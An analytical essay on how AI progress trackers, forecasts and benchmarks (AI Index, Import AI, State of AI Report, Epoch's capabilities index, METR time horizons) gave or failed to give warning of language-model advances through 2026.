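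In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued from principle that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns, from patterns alone, to imitate one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

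Branwen relied on a trend across model sizes, while Marcus relied on the quality of one model at one date. A list of failures is good evidence about whether to trust a system today, but forecasting the next system also requires knowing whether the failures become rarer as models grow. Anyone could easily have checked this in early 2020 by giving the frog prompt to each of the four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released by then.

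Bender and Koller are harder to grade because their main claim is about meaning, not test scores, and one can accept it and still expect very useful models. Their examples were easier to refute. An appendix showed GPT-2 failing at simple sums, but by the time they presented the paper in July 2020, GPT-3 had got every two-digit addition right. A reader who took their octopus thought experiment as a guide to what such programs could soon do would have been badly misled. Marcus's complaint that the models produce confident-sounding falsehoods held up better, but hundreds of millions of people used them anyway.

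The believers look impressive today partly because people remember them for having been right, which can exaggerate how much insight they had. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people made bold predictions about AI in 2019 and 2020. Five had real insight and a 60% chance of being right, and the other 195 had a 5% chance of being right by luck. On average, 3 insightful people and about 10 lucky ones would be right, so fewer than a quarter of the successful forecasters would have had any insight. If the same people then made a second, unrelated prediction, about 1.8 of the insightful and 0.5 of the lucky would be right again, so insightful people would make up almost four fifths of those who were right twice.

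Sceptics face the reverse effect, because the examples people quote most are the ones that later models handled. Some famous doubters also changed their minds in public. Cotra quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had long expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years. In 2023 he said that the progress had "completely caught me off guard".

A policymaker in 2020 could not have known which commentator would turn out to be right, but could have judged Branwen's argument on its merits by checking the curves in the GPT-3 paper. The argument came too late to warn of prompting, which GPT-3 had just demonstrated, but it preceded ChatGPT by 30 months. It was also vaguer than it seems in hindsight, because Branwen expected more capable models but did not predict that a chatbot would reach the public in late 2022.

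Daniel Kokotajlo made riskier predictions in an August 2021 essay that described each year to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* includes his own evaluation of the essay. Dated claims like his are much easier to check than a general belief in scale, though ideally someone other than Kokotajlo would evaluate them.

### The 2021 forecasts on MATH and MMLU

In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, organised a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind that removed some of this vagueness. Participants, including superforecasters (people who have consistently beaten experts and the public at predicting events), gave probabilities for six questions about AI, two of them about language models.

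One forecast concerned MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice papers for university entrance. The other concerned MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students. Both benchmarks suited large language models better than SuperGLUE did. GPT-3 held the MMLU record at 44%, while most other models scored close to 25%, the result expected from guessing. The best score on MATH was about 7%. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had warned that accuracy was rising so slowly with model size that scale alone would not be enough.

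| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had considered both results extremely unlikely. They saw very little chance of models scoring even 20% on MATH by 2022. They expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but models reached 50% in 2022. Cotra reports that Steinhardt considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues.

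The timing of the MATH result should worry dashboard designers. The best published score was about 7% until 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline, when a paper on Google's Minerva model raised it to 50%. On 28 June, a chart of records would have shown no progress in 17 months, and a forecast of 13% would have looked too optimistic. A score of about 20% already existed, but it was unpublished, so no outside reader could have seen it.

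The contest came after GPT-3, so it could have warned only of the mass use of language models. Its most valuable result was the forecasters' error. By July 2022, five months before ChatGPT, anyone could see that skilled forecasters had badly underestimated language models on two different tests, though the tests were not independent, since many of the same improvements raised both scores. When a wrong forecast includes probabilities, it still shows how surprised the forecasters should be, which a chart of rising scores cannot show.

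Steinhardt learned from his earlier forecasts. In mid-2022 he made new ones for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer had no such feedback on earlier forecasts, and many had not made any before.

What forecasters had learned about scores did not carry over to training costs. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. GPT-3 had cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from there, the rate Epoch AI reports, they would pass $180 million in 2023.

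### Forecasts since 2025

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress, at least on some measures. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that events they promised within six months typically took between 6 and 18 months. Todd's own projections from March 2025, which extrapolated existing trends to the end of 2026, were also too slow, although many readers had accused the article that contained them of repeating company hype.

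Company leaders know about unreleased systems, which plausibly helps them forecast better. But they also have money at stake, and they were optimistic in slower years too. The most optimistic group will look most accurate in any period of rapid progress, whether or not it has insight, and Todd's ranking covers only one period of 18 months. The ranking is therefore better evidence of the direction of the error, which matches what Cotra found for 2021 and 2022, than of whom to trust.

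Not all forecasts have this error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts for two tests of research engineering and programming were also right or fairly close. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low. People can evidently predict next year's score on a familiar test quite well, as they did for SuperGLUE in 2021, but this helps little when the test does not measure the important change.

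The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because the predictions have no probabilities attached, and a cautious forecaster could get 90% by predicting the obvious. But readers can look up the report's predictions for each year, while the early AI Index gave them only the one forecast about SuperGLUE.

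## Annual publication and abandoned trackers

Stanford published no AI Index in 2020, so the latest edition available that year was from December 2019. The EFF had stopped updating its tracker two years earlier. Some of the failure to warn may therefore be due to the timing of updates rather than the choice of indicators.

### The average delay

Suppose a report comes out every T months, and its editors need p months to produce it after the last date on which they accept new results. A result that appears just before this date reaches readers after p months. One that appears just after it has to wait for the next edition, and takes T + p months. If results appear evenly through the year, the average lies halfway between:

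average delay = T/2 + p

If a yearly report takes three months to produce, it covers results an average of nine months after they come out, though the delay for a particular result can be anywhere from 3 to 15 months.

Brown and colleagues submitted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, and the AI Index covered it in March 2021, between nine and ten months later. This delay was ordinary, since the two editions were about 15 months apart and the formula gives an average delay of 10.5 months for a gap of that length. An edition in December 2020 could have covered the paper after six or seven months, so the missing edition delayed coverage by about three months.

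Production time (p) varied widely between indicators. In the 2018 edition, Sam Bowman commented on BERT, which was then little more than a month old, so an expert's remark could be published within weeks. The same edition's count of AI papers stopped at the end of 2017, so p was about 11 months and the average delay was about 17 months. The patent figures stopped in 2014, so their average delay was more than four years.

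Yearly editions are also poorly suited to short-lived benchmarks. Systems passed the human score on GLUE about 13 months after its release, so a chart with one point a year would normally show only one point during the rise. Editors can plot several dates in one edition, as they did in 2018, but only one edition came out before systems passed the human score, and the next appeared six months afterward. Systems took about 20 months to pass the human score on SuperGLUE, but again only one edition came out in that time because there was none in 2020.

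Jack Clark, a member of the AI Index's steering committee, was meanwhile writing a weekly newsletter called Import AI. *Import AI 140*, published around 1 April 2019, reported that a Stanford team had raised the GLUE record from 83.1 to 83.2 on 20 March, and that Alibaba had since reached 83.3. It also broke down the Stanford team's result on RTE, one of GLUE's nine tasks. An older type of network scored 58.9. Starting from BERT raised this to 76.5, extra training on similar tasks raised it to 83.4, and two refinements brought it to 85.1. Less than six months after BERT appeared, a reader could therefore see that it accounted for two thirds of the gain on this task, though every version still relied on training for the task.

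### Trackers and contests that ended

According to EFF's notice on the archived tracker, the project was active during 2017 and nobody has updated it since. The notice gives no reason, but the tracker must have taken a lot of work to maintain. Eckersley and Nasser drew on eight earlier collections of results, one of them by Clark and Miles Brundage. They entered many scores by hand, and also edited by hand the scores that a program had gathered from other websites.

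The last updates came about 14 months before GPT-2 beat the previous record on all three of the tracker's measures of text prediction. Because each entry named the system behind the score, an updated version would have shown GPT-2 at the top of three charts, though OpenAI had not trained it specially for any of them. No other early dashboard had charts on which GPT-2 would have stood out so clearly.

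Two other data series were interrupted in the same period. The ImageNet competition, which had tested image recognition since 2010, held its last round in 2017. Researchers kept using the photographs, but anyone who wanted to extend the chart had to collect scores from papers instead of an official table. The training contest DAWNBench gave way to MLPerf, which used a different accuracy measure. If results shift when one test replaces another, a reader can't tell whether the technology changed or only the test. The two contests overlapped for more than a year, long enough for someone to run one system under both sets of rules and work out how to connect the results. These interruptions did little harm to a reader interested in language models, since the figures that changed source were about image recognition. The AI Index did more harm by repeatedly replacing its own language tests.

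### The end of Papers with Code

Papers with Code survived much longer. In October 2020, it had 3,000 leaderboards and more than 25,000 papers with code, according to *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020). Meta, which had acquired the site, closed it in July 2025, on the 24th or 25th according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. CodeSOTA runs its own leaderboards and benefits from the idea that the closure left a gap, but the online-course company Coursera gives the same month. Users discovered the closure when the site's address began redirecting them elsewhere. Neither account gives Meta's reason.

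The old data is still public, but nobody maintains the leaderboards. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), the Papers With Code address now leads to Trending Papers, a page run by the AI model and data set host Hugging Face. Trending Papers lists popular research with links to its code. This helps programmers find something to try, but the page tracks how much attention research gets instead of how well models perform.

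Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, has been building a closer successor. AI agents read the papers and fill in the leaderboards, and Niels checks the results. This removes much of the typing EFF's staff had to do. But at the start, Niels included only influential papers already known to hold the best results. A leaderboard compiled this way can be up to date and still be unlikely to draw attention to an overlooked result. Several other organisations now keep continuously updated measures of AI.

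### Import AI on GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Import AI 134* (Clark, 2019) covered GPT-2 five days after OpenAI announced it. Clark repeated OpenAI's summary, including the essential fact that the model could do tasks it had not been trained for. The rest of the item discussed whether to publish such models and the strain of arguing on Twitter for several days. GPT-2 came last among the issue's eight news items, and the issue's title did not mention it.

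Over the next six weeks the newsletter carried more evidence of the same kind. Clark summarised an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from the history of chess, Go and speech recognition that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The following issue described a network that had been trained only to predict text. Researchers had found two units in it that tracked whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural until the verb appeared.

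A regular reader could have connected these items with GPT-2, but the same issues also contained reasons not to. Microsoft had won a text-adventure-playing contest with a program that depended on many hand-written modules. Google had built a robot that threw objects into boxes by combining learning with hand-written physics, and Clark called it a counterexample to some arguments that computation is the main factor in AI research.

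Import AI was slower to cover GPT-3, which OpenAI had published without a blog post. *Import AI 200* (Clark, 2020) came out on 8 June, 11 days after the GPT-3 paper, and did not mention it, although Clark had co-written the paper. On 16 June, *Import AI 201* (Clark, 2020) discussed a guide to training large language models that drew on the scaling laws. People had said in 2019 that language research was having its "ImageNet moment". Clark recalled that the 2012 ImageNet results had led to a wave of applications, and asked whether the same was now beginning with language. His question was a better hint of what was coming than anything in the AI Index's charts, but it appeared only at the end of a short item.

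On 29 June, *Import AI 203* (Clark, 2020) ran a piece by Matthew van der Merwe on the fiction Gwern Branwen had been producing with GPT-3. It quoted Branwen's view that the model could attempt almost any task involving text "purely by example or instruction". Readers had a one-line description of prompting 32 days after the GPT-3 paper came out. The piece was again the last of eight items. The newsletter's policy section always came near the end, so the placement did not reflect a judgement of importance, but a busy reader could easily have stopped before reaching it. Branwen's own newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), also had a section on GPT-3 and the implications of scaling.

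### The State of AI Report of October 2020

The State of AI Report also comes out yearly, but its 2020 edition happened to appear on 1 October, four months after the GPT-3 paper and five months before the AI Index. Hogarth and Benaich put the new language models first in their summary of the year's research. They explained that models like GPT-3 made fine-tuning for each task unnecessary. They also gave a likely training budget of $10 million and showed the scaling laws.

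They also reported GPT-3's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, hardly better than guessing, and its confidence in an answer was a poor indicator of whether the answer was correct. An official deciding what to do about such models would have learned more from these results than from the AI Index's statement that GPT-3 had not beaten the specialised systems on SuperGLUE.

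Other slides would have misled readers about what was coming. One presented evidence that small models could beat large ones at dialogue. On a test of picking the right reply from 100 candidates, a model from the London company PolyAI scored 68.2% and BERT scored 24.0%, although BERT was more than 20 times as large. This was relevant to companies that wanted to choose among prepared replies. But ChatGPT writes its replies, and the slide included no models that do so, such as GPT-3. A reader would have expected progress in conversation to come from small specialised systems, two years before a large general one reached the public. Another slide included a warning that cutting the error rate on ImageNet to 1% would cost more than a hundred billion billion dollars without a new breakthrough.

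The edition's forecasts correctly anticipated larger language models but overestimated how large they would become. The web version, Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report 2020* (2020), predicted that someone would build a language model with 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher, one of the leading models of 2021, had 280 billion parameters.

These publications were less independent than they look. OpenAI's *Dario Amodei Press Statement* lists Clark as the company's policy director and as co-chair of the AI Index, and Hogarth and Benaich thank him for reviewing their report. Clark therefore had a part in GPT-3, the weekly newsletter and both annual reviews. The AI Index covered GPT-3 late, but not because its leaders heard about it late.

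### What faster publication would have changed

If a signal appears L months before the event, a report carries it in time only if the delay is shorter than L. For results spread evenly between editions, the chance of this is

(L − p) / T

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The table compares a yearly report that takes three months to produce with a monthly one that takes two weeks, for which the average delay is one month. It assumes that the editors recognise the signal and include it.

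| Signal | Event | Lead time | Chance that a yearly report is in time | Average notice from a monthly report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT, June 2018 | BERT, October 2018 | 4 months | 8% | 3 months |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 15 months | 100% | 14 months |
| Scaling laws, January 2020 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 4 months | 8% | 3 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 30 months | 100% | 29 months |

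Publication speed matters most in the two rows with a four-month lead, where a yearly report would almost always come too late. Even so, three months' notice would not have helped a school system or a legislature much.

A yearly report was frequent enough to cover GPT-2 in time, but the 2019 AI Index left the model out. Monthly editions with the same charts would presumably have left it out too. Coverage of GPT-3 appeared in the AI Index 20 months before ChatGPT's release, in the State of AI Report 26 months before, and in Import AI 29 months before. The extra months would have been welcome, but 20 months was already a usable warning.

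Papers with Code is the best test of whether faster updates would have helped, because volunteers could add a result on the day a paper appeared. Its SuperGLUE leaderboard would only have shown GPT-3 well behind T5. Its LAMBADA leaderboard would have shown GPT-3 beating the previous record by 18 points, but a reader had to be watching that leaderboard out of 3,000. A weekly chart of the best SuperGLUE score would have misled readers for most of 2020, because it would have shown the same record about fifty times in a row while prompting was emerging.

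Frequent reports also bring more false alarms. Suppose a reader's rule for spotting important changes gives a false alarm in 1% of reports. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 1% with a single annual report, but 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²) with 52 independent weekly reports. At eight items an issue, Import AI gave its subscribers about 400 pieces of news a year to sort through, including GPT-2. An annual AI Index with one added line for scores achieved without task-specific training would have given readers more warning of what was coming in 2020 than a weekly edition of its existing charts.

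## How AI capability is tracked in 2026

Most of today's trackers are updated more often than the early AI Index was, but what they measure has changed more. Their compilers give one model many tests without training it for each one, then put the results on a common scale or convert them into hours of human work. A system like GPT-3 would now appear on the charts. However, tests still stop being useful quickly, and most still cover only work that a computer can mark.

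### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark can compare two models only if both have taken it and it is not far too easy or far too hard for either. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff in designing a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are equally hard, the test can detect small differences between models, but only near that level of difficulty. If they range from easy to very hard, the test covers more models, but the results are noisy because each level has few questions. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

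Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short-lived tests into one long scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fixed the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of pronoun puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

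The table applies the formula to the capabilities they estimated for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The two harder tests are invented.

| Test | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4 (C = 1.60) | GPT-5 (C = 2.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% |
| Harder test | 2.0 | 3 | 23% | 88% |
| Hardest test | 3.5 | 3 | 0.3% | 7% |

Suppose a new model is run on only the hardest test and scores 50%. Its capability is then 3.5, which can be compared with GPT-4's 1.60 even if GPT-4 was never run on that test, because other models were run on several tests and so link them. Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a program adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance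 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Epoch AI scales its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Separate indices cover mathematics, software and hacking.

This repairs one of the worst faults of the early AI Index, whose editors changed their language tests so often that no trend survived three editions. Tests can now be added or dropped without interrupting the scale. But the index cannot correct for what the tests leave out. Developers can also raise their scores by tuning their models to well-known benchmarks, which Epoch AI thinks may make open-weight models (those anyone can download) look better than they are. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adds that the index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings, such as how long the model thinks. The index would therefore miss an advance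 that let a model reach the same score with much less effort, just as SuperGLUE scores did not show how few examples GPT-3 needed.

The size of a gain is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing measure of AI works like degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. If he is right, the index can rank models, but a straight line on its chart does not prove that progress is steady. Ho and colleagues themselves point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although no model had changed.

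### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a unit that people outside the field can understand, which is the time a task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than the expert.

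METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

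A model's success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, so a 50% rate doesn't mean it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

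| Date of estimate | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

The last row comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found seven months for 2019 to early 2025, with signs of a speed-up in 2024. The table fits the faster rate, since an increase from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months is between five and six doublings.

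The pace surprised even people who follow the chart closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, about a working week.

### How reliable the horizon is

According to *Against the METR graph*, an article on the news site Transformer, a Google DeepMind engineer called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter greatly. The recent points on METR's graph are very uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined the roughly 230 tasks used until then and found that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a margin of error of a factor of two in both directions.

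A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that METR had made public. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR accepted the high scores as probably genuine.

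The curve can also give a model a worse result when its performance improves. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which then extends too far toward long tasks. Without the failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% earlier.

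Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. METR estimates that four out of five timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher has to guess its length, and four out of five guesses are within a factor of four. Because these estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high. The analyst thought correcting for this could cut the highest time horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

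Even perfectly measured human task times may not correspond consistently to difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that they do. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model progressing through the easier range would seem to improve suddenly on METR's chart.

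*Interpreting the METR time horizons post* describes the problem the horizon was meant to solve: nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of future systems if benchmarks hard enough for them don't exist yet. A horizon in hours has no upper limit, but measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger collection nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update needed much longer tasks.

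METR also added tasks that require judgement, the area critics had pressed hardest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article does report some progress at designing evaluations, where newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that require judgement to remain hard to establish.

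*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted ECI scores into time horizons, meaning the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of AI. The converted time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The size of that gap depends partly on the conversion. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted horizons well (it explained 85% of the variation in their logarithm), but they fitted the relationship to earlier models with much shorter horizons. Employees may also give a model jobs that nobody could do from the instructions provided. Even a three- or fourfold error would leave most of the gap. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because an employee who knows the project would usually be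 faster. The horizon is good evidence that models are improving quickly at self-contained technical work, but weak evidence of how much of an ordinary job they can take over.

### The 2026 AI Index

The AI Index is still an annual report. The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026, and its nine chapters cover subjects including research, the economy, medicine and public opinion. In *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), Stanford HAI warns of a widening gap between how fast AI is advancing and people's ability to measure and manage it.

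The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers far more kinds of work than the early editions did. It includes tests of using a computer, fixing software, preparing tax returns, processing mortgages and reading case law, as well as mathematics and video. Its main chart shows the best score each year as a percentage of the human score on the same test. Models have passed the human level on SuperGLUE and on MMLU, the exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 44%. They were still below the human level at using a computer, although accuracy on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from about 12% to 66.3% in a year.

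This edition covers saturation in more detail than earlier ones did. It reports that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions designed to be hard for AI, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. This edition also has a section on bad questions, leaked answers and developers who report better results than outsiders can reproduce, whereas the early editions said little about errors in the tests.

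However, one of its most striking figures may be misleading. The highlights give error rates of "up to 42%" on widely used tests, with the highest rate for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The chart behind the claim has "Precision@50" on its axis, which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that proved to be faulty. If it means that here, reviewers found about 21 faulty questions among 50 that a program had picked out, and the error rate for the whole test could be far lower.

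The 2026 edition also has an indicator for conversation, which the early ones lacked. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 and OpenAI's had 1,481, so voters would prefer Anthropic's about 53% of the time. In May 2023, the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points, so voters would have preferred the closed model about 73% of the time.

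This is a great improvement on the Loebner Prize, because users choose the questions and voting is continuous. But voters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, and the ratings are relative, so they would not change if every model improved equally. The editors also cite research suggesting that developers can raise a model's ranking by adapting it to the site.

### Government and OECD reporting

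The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023 and focused mainly on abilities that could be dangerous, such as hacking and advice on biology and chemistry. For hacking, the institute measured tasks by how long they would take a person, much as METR does, and found that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It also sorted tasks by the experience a person would need. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

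The institute can test some models before their release, which could shorten the kind of publication delay that caught forecasters of the MATH benchmark by surprise in 2022. But the government sees the results first, and the public sees them only when the institute decides to report them. The institute mostly reports trends without naming the models, so the trends are hard for outsiders to check.

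The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, based its AI Capability Indicators on human abilities instead of existing tests. The indicators, published in June 2025, cover nine areas, including language, social interaction, creativity, critical thinking and handling objects. Experts described five levels for each area, with the fifth matching human ability, and judged which level current systems had reached. Using evidence up to late 2024, they placed AI at level 2 or 3 in every area. They rated language models at level 3 for language, and AI at level 2 for social interaction and problem solving.

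These indicators can cover an ability even if nobody has a good test for it, and a list of this kind would have continued to include dialogue and common sense after 2017. However, they are too coarse to give much warning. A rating can change only four times between the simplest systems and human ability, so it may stay the same through several years of rapid progress. Convening experts to revise it also takes time.

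### FrontierMath and paid freelance work

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, with answers that a computer can check. Tier 4, its most difficult part, consists of research-level problems. When it opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after it opened.

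The ECI formula shows why a score of 5% gave little idea of how long the test would last. Suppose the best models start at GPT-5's capability of 2.65 and improve by 0.55 units a year. If the test has a slope of 10, a score of 5% means that its difficulty is 2.94, and the best models will reach 50% in about six months. If the slope is 2, the difficulty is 4.12, and they will take almost three years. Until some model does fairly well, researchers can't tell from the scores which slope is right. Ho and colleagues placed Tier 4 among the hardest tests on their scale in late 2025, but for this reason they suspected that their estimates for the newest benchmarks were too high.

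The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to employment. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model.

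This progress was also very fast, so the earlier score of 2.5% did not mean that freelancers were safe for years. But the test still separates the leading models. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, scored about 21% according to Anthropic's figures. A project can fail because of a corrupted file, a missed instruction or an ugly design, whereas a FrontierMath problem needs only the right answer.

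*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a smaller test of the same kind, in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard expected of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

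GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the employee standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were about level on the ECI. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and graders at a research group may care about qualities that other employers don't. Still, few tests come as close to measuring whether an employer would accept the work.

### Did benchmarks miss economic effects because AI was weak?

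Models passed one test after another while the economy changed much more slowly. One explanation is that the test designers expected AI to stay weak. In 2016, language model researchers rarely imagined models doing paid work. They wrote simple questions that were easy to write and might reflect some underlying skill. Models then improved so fast that the questions became obsolete before anyone replaced them with realistic tasks.

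This fits the tests of 2018 and 2019 well. One SuperGLUE task is to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. No employer pays someone to do that, but it was a sensible test for systems that often got it wrong. Tests of operating a computer or repairing software only became worthwhile when models had some chance of passing them.

Epoch AI wrote the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems to test the strongest models in the world. Within 14 months, a model could solve nearly all of them but complete only a fifth of the freelance projects in another benchmark. The gap arose mainly because the designers of Tier 4 chose problems with answers that a computer can check, rather than because they underestimated AI. METR's original tasks were also limited to work that a computer can check, although many of them were long and otherwise realistic.

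Paying people to mark answers is expensive, but a computer can mark thousands overnight for almost nothing. Developers can also use automatic marking to train their models, so models improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test. Low expectations may explain why the old tests were so simple, but the cost of marking better explains why many of the new ones still provide little information about jobs. Some economic effects also depend on things no test of a model can measure, such as the model's price or a company's willingness to reorganise.

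### Could a common scale reveal a new kind of ability?

The ECI can include a new ability only after someone has written a test for it and enough models have been tested on it. Before then, the ability affects a model's score only if it also helps on the older tests. The same limit would have applied if the index had existed in May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared.

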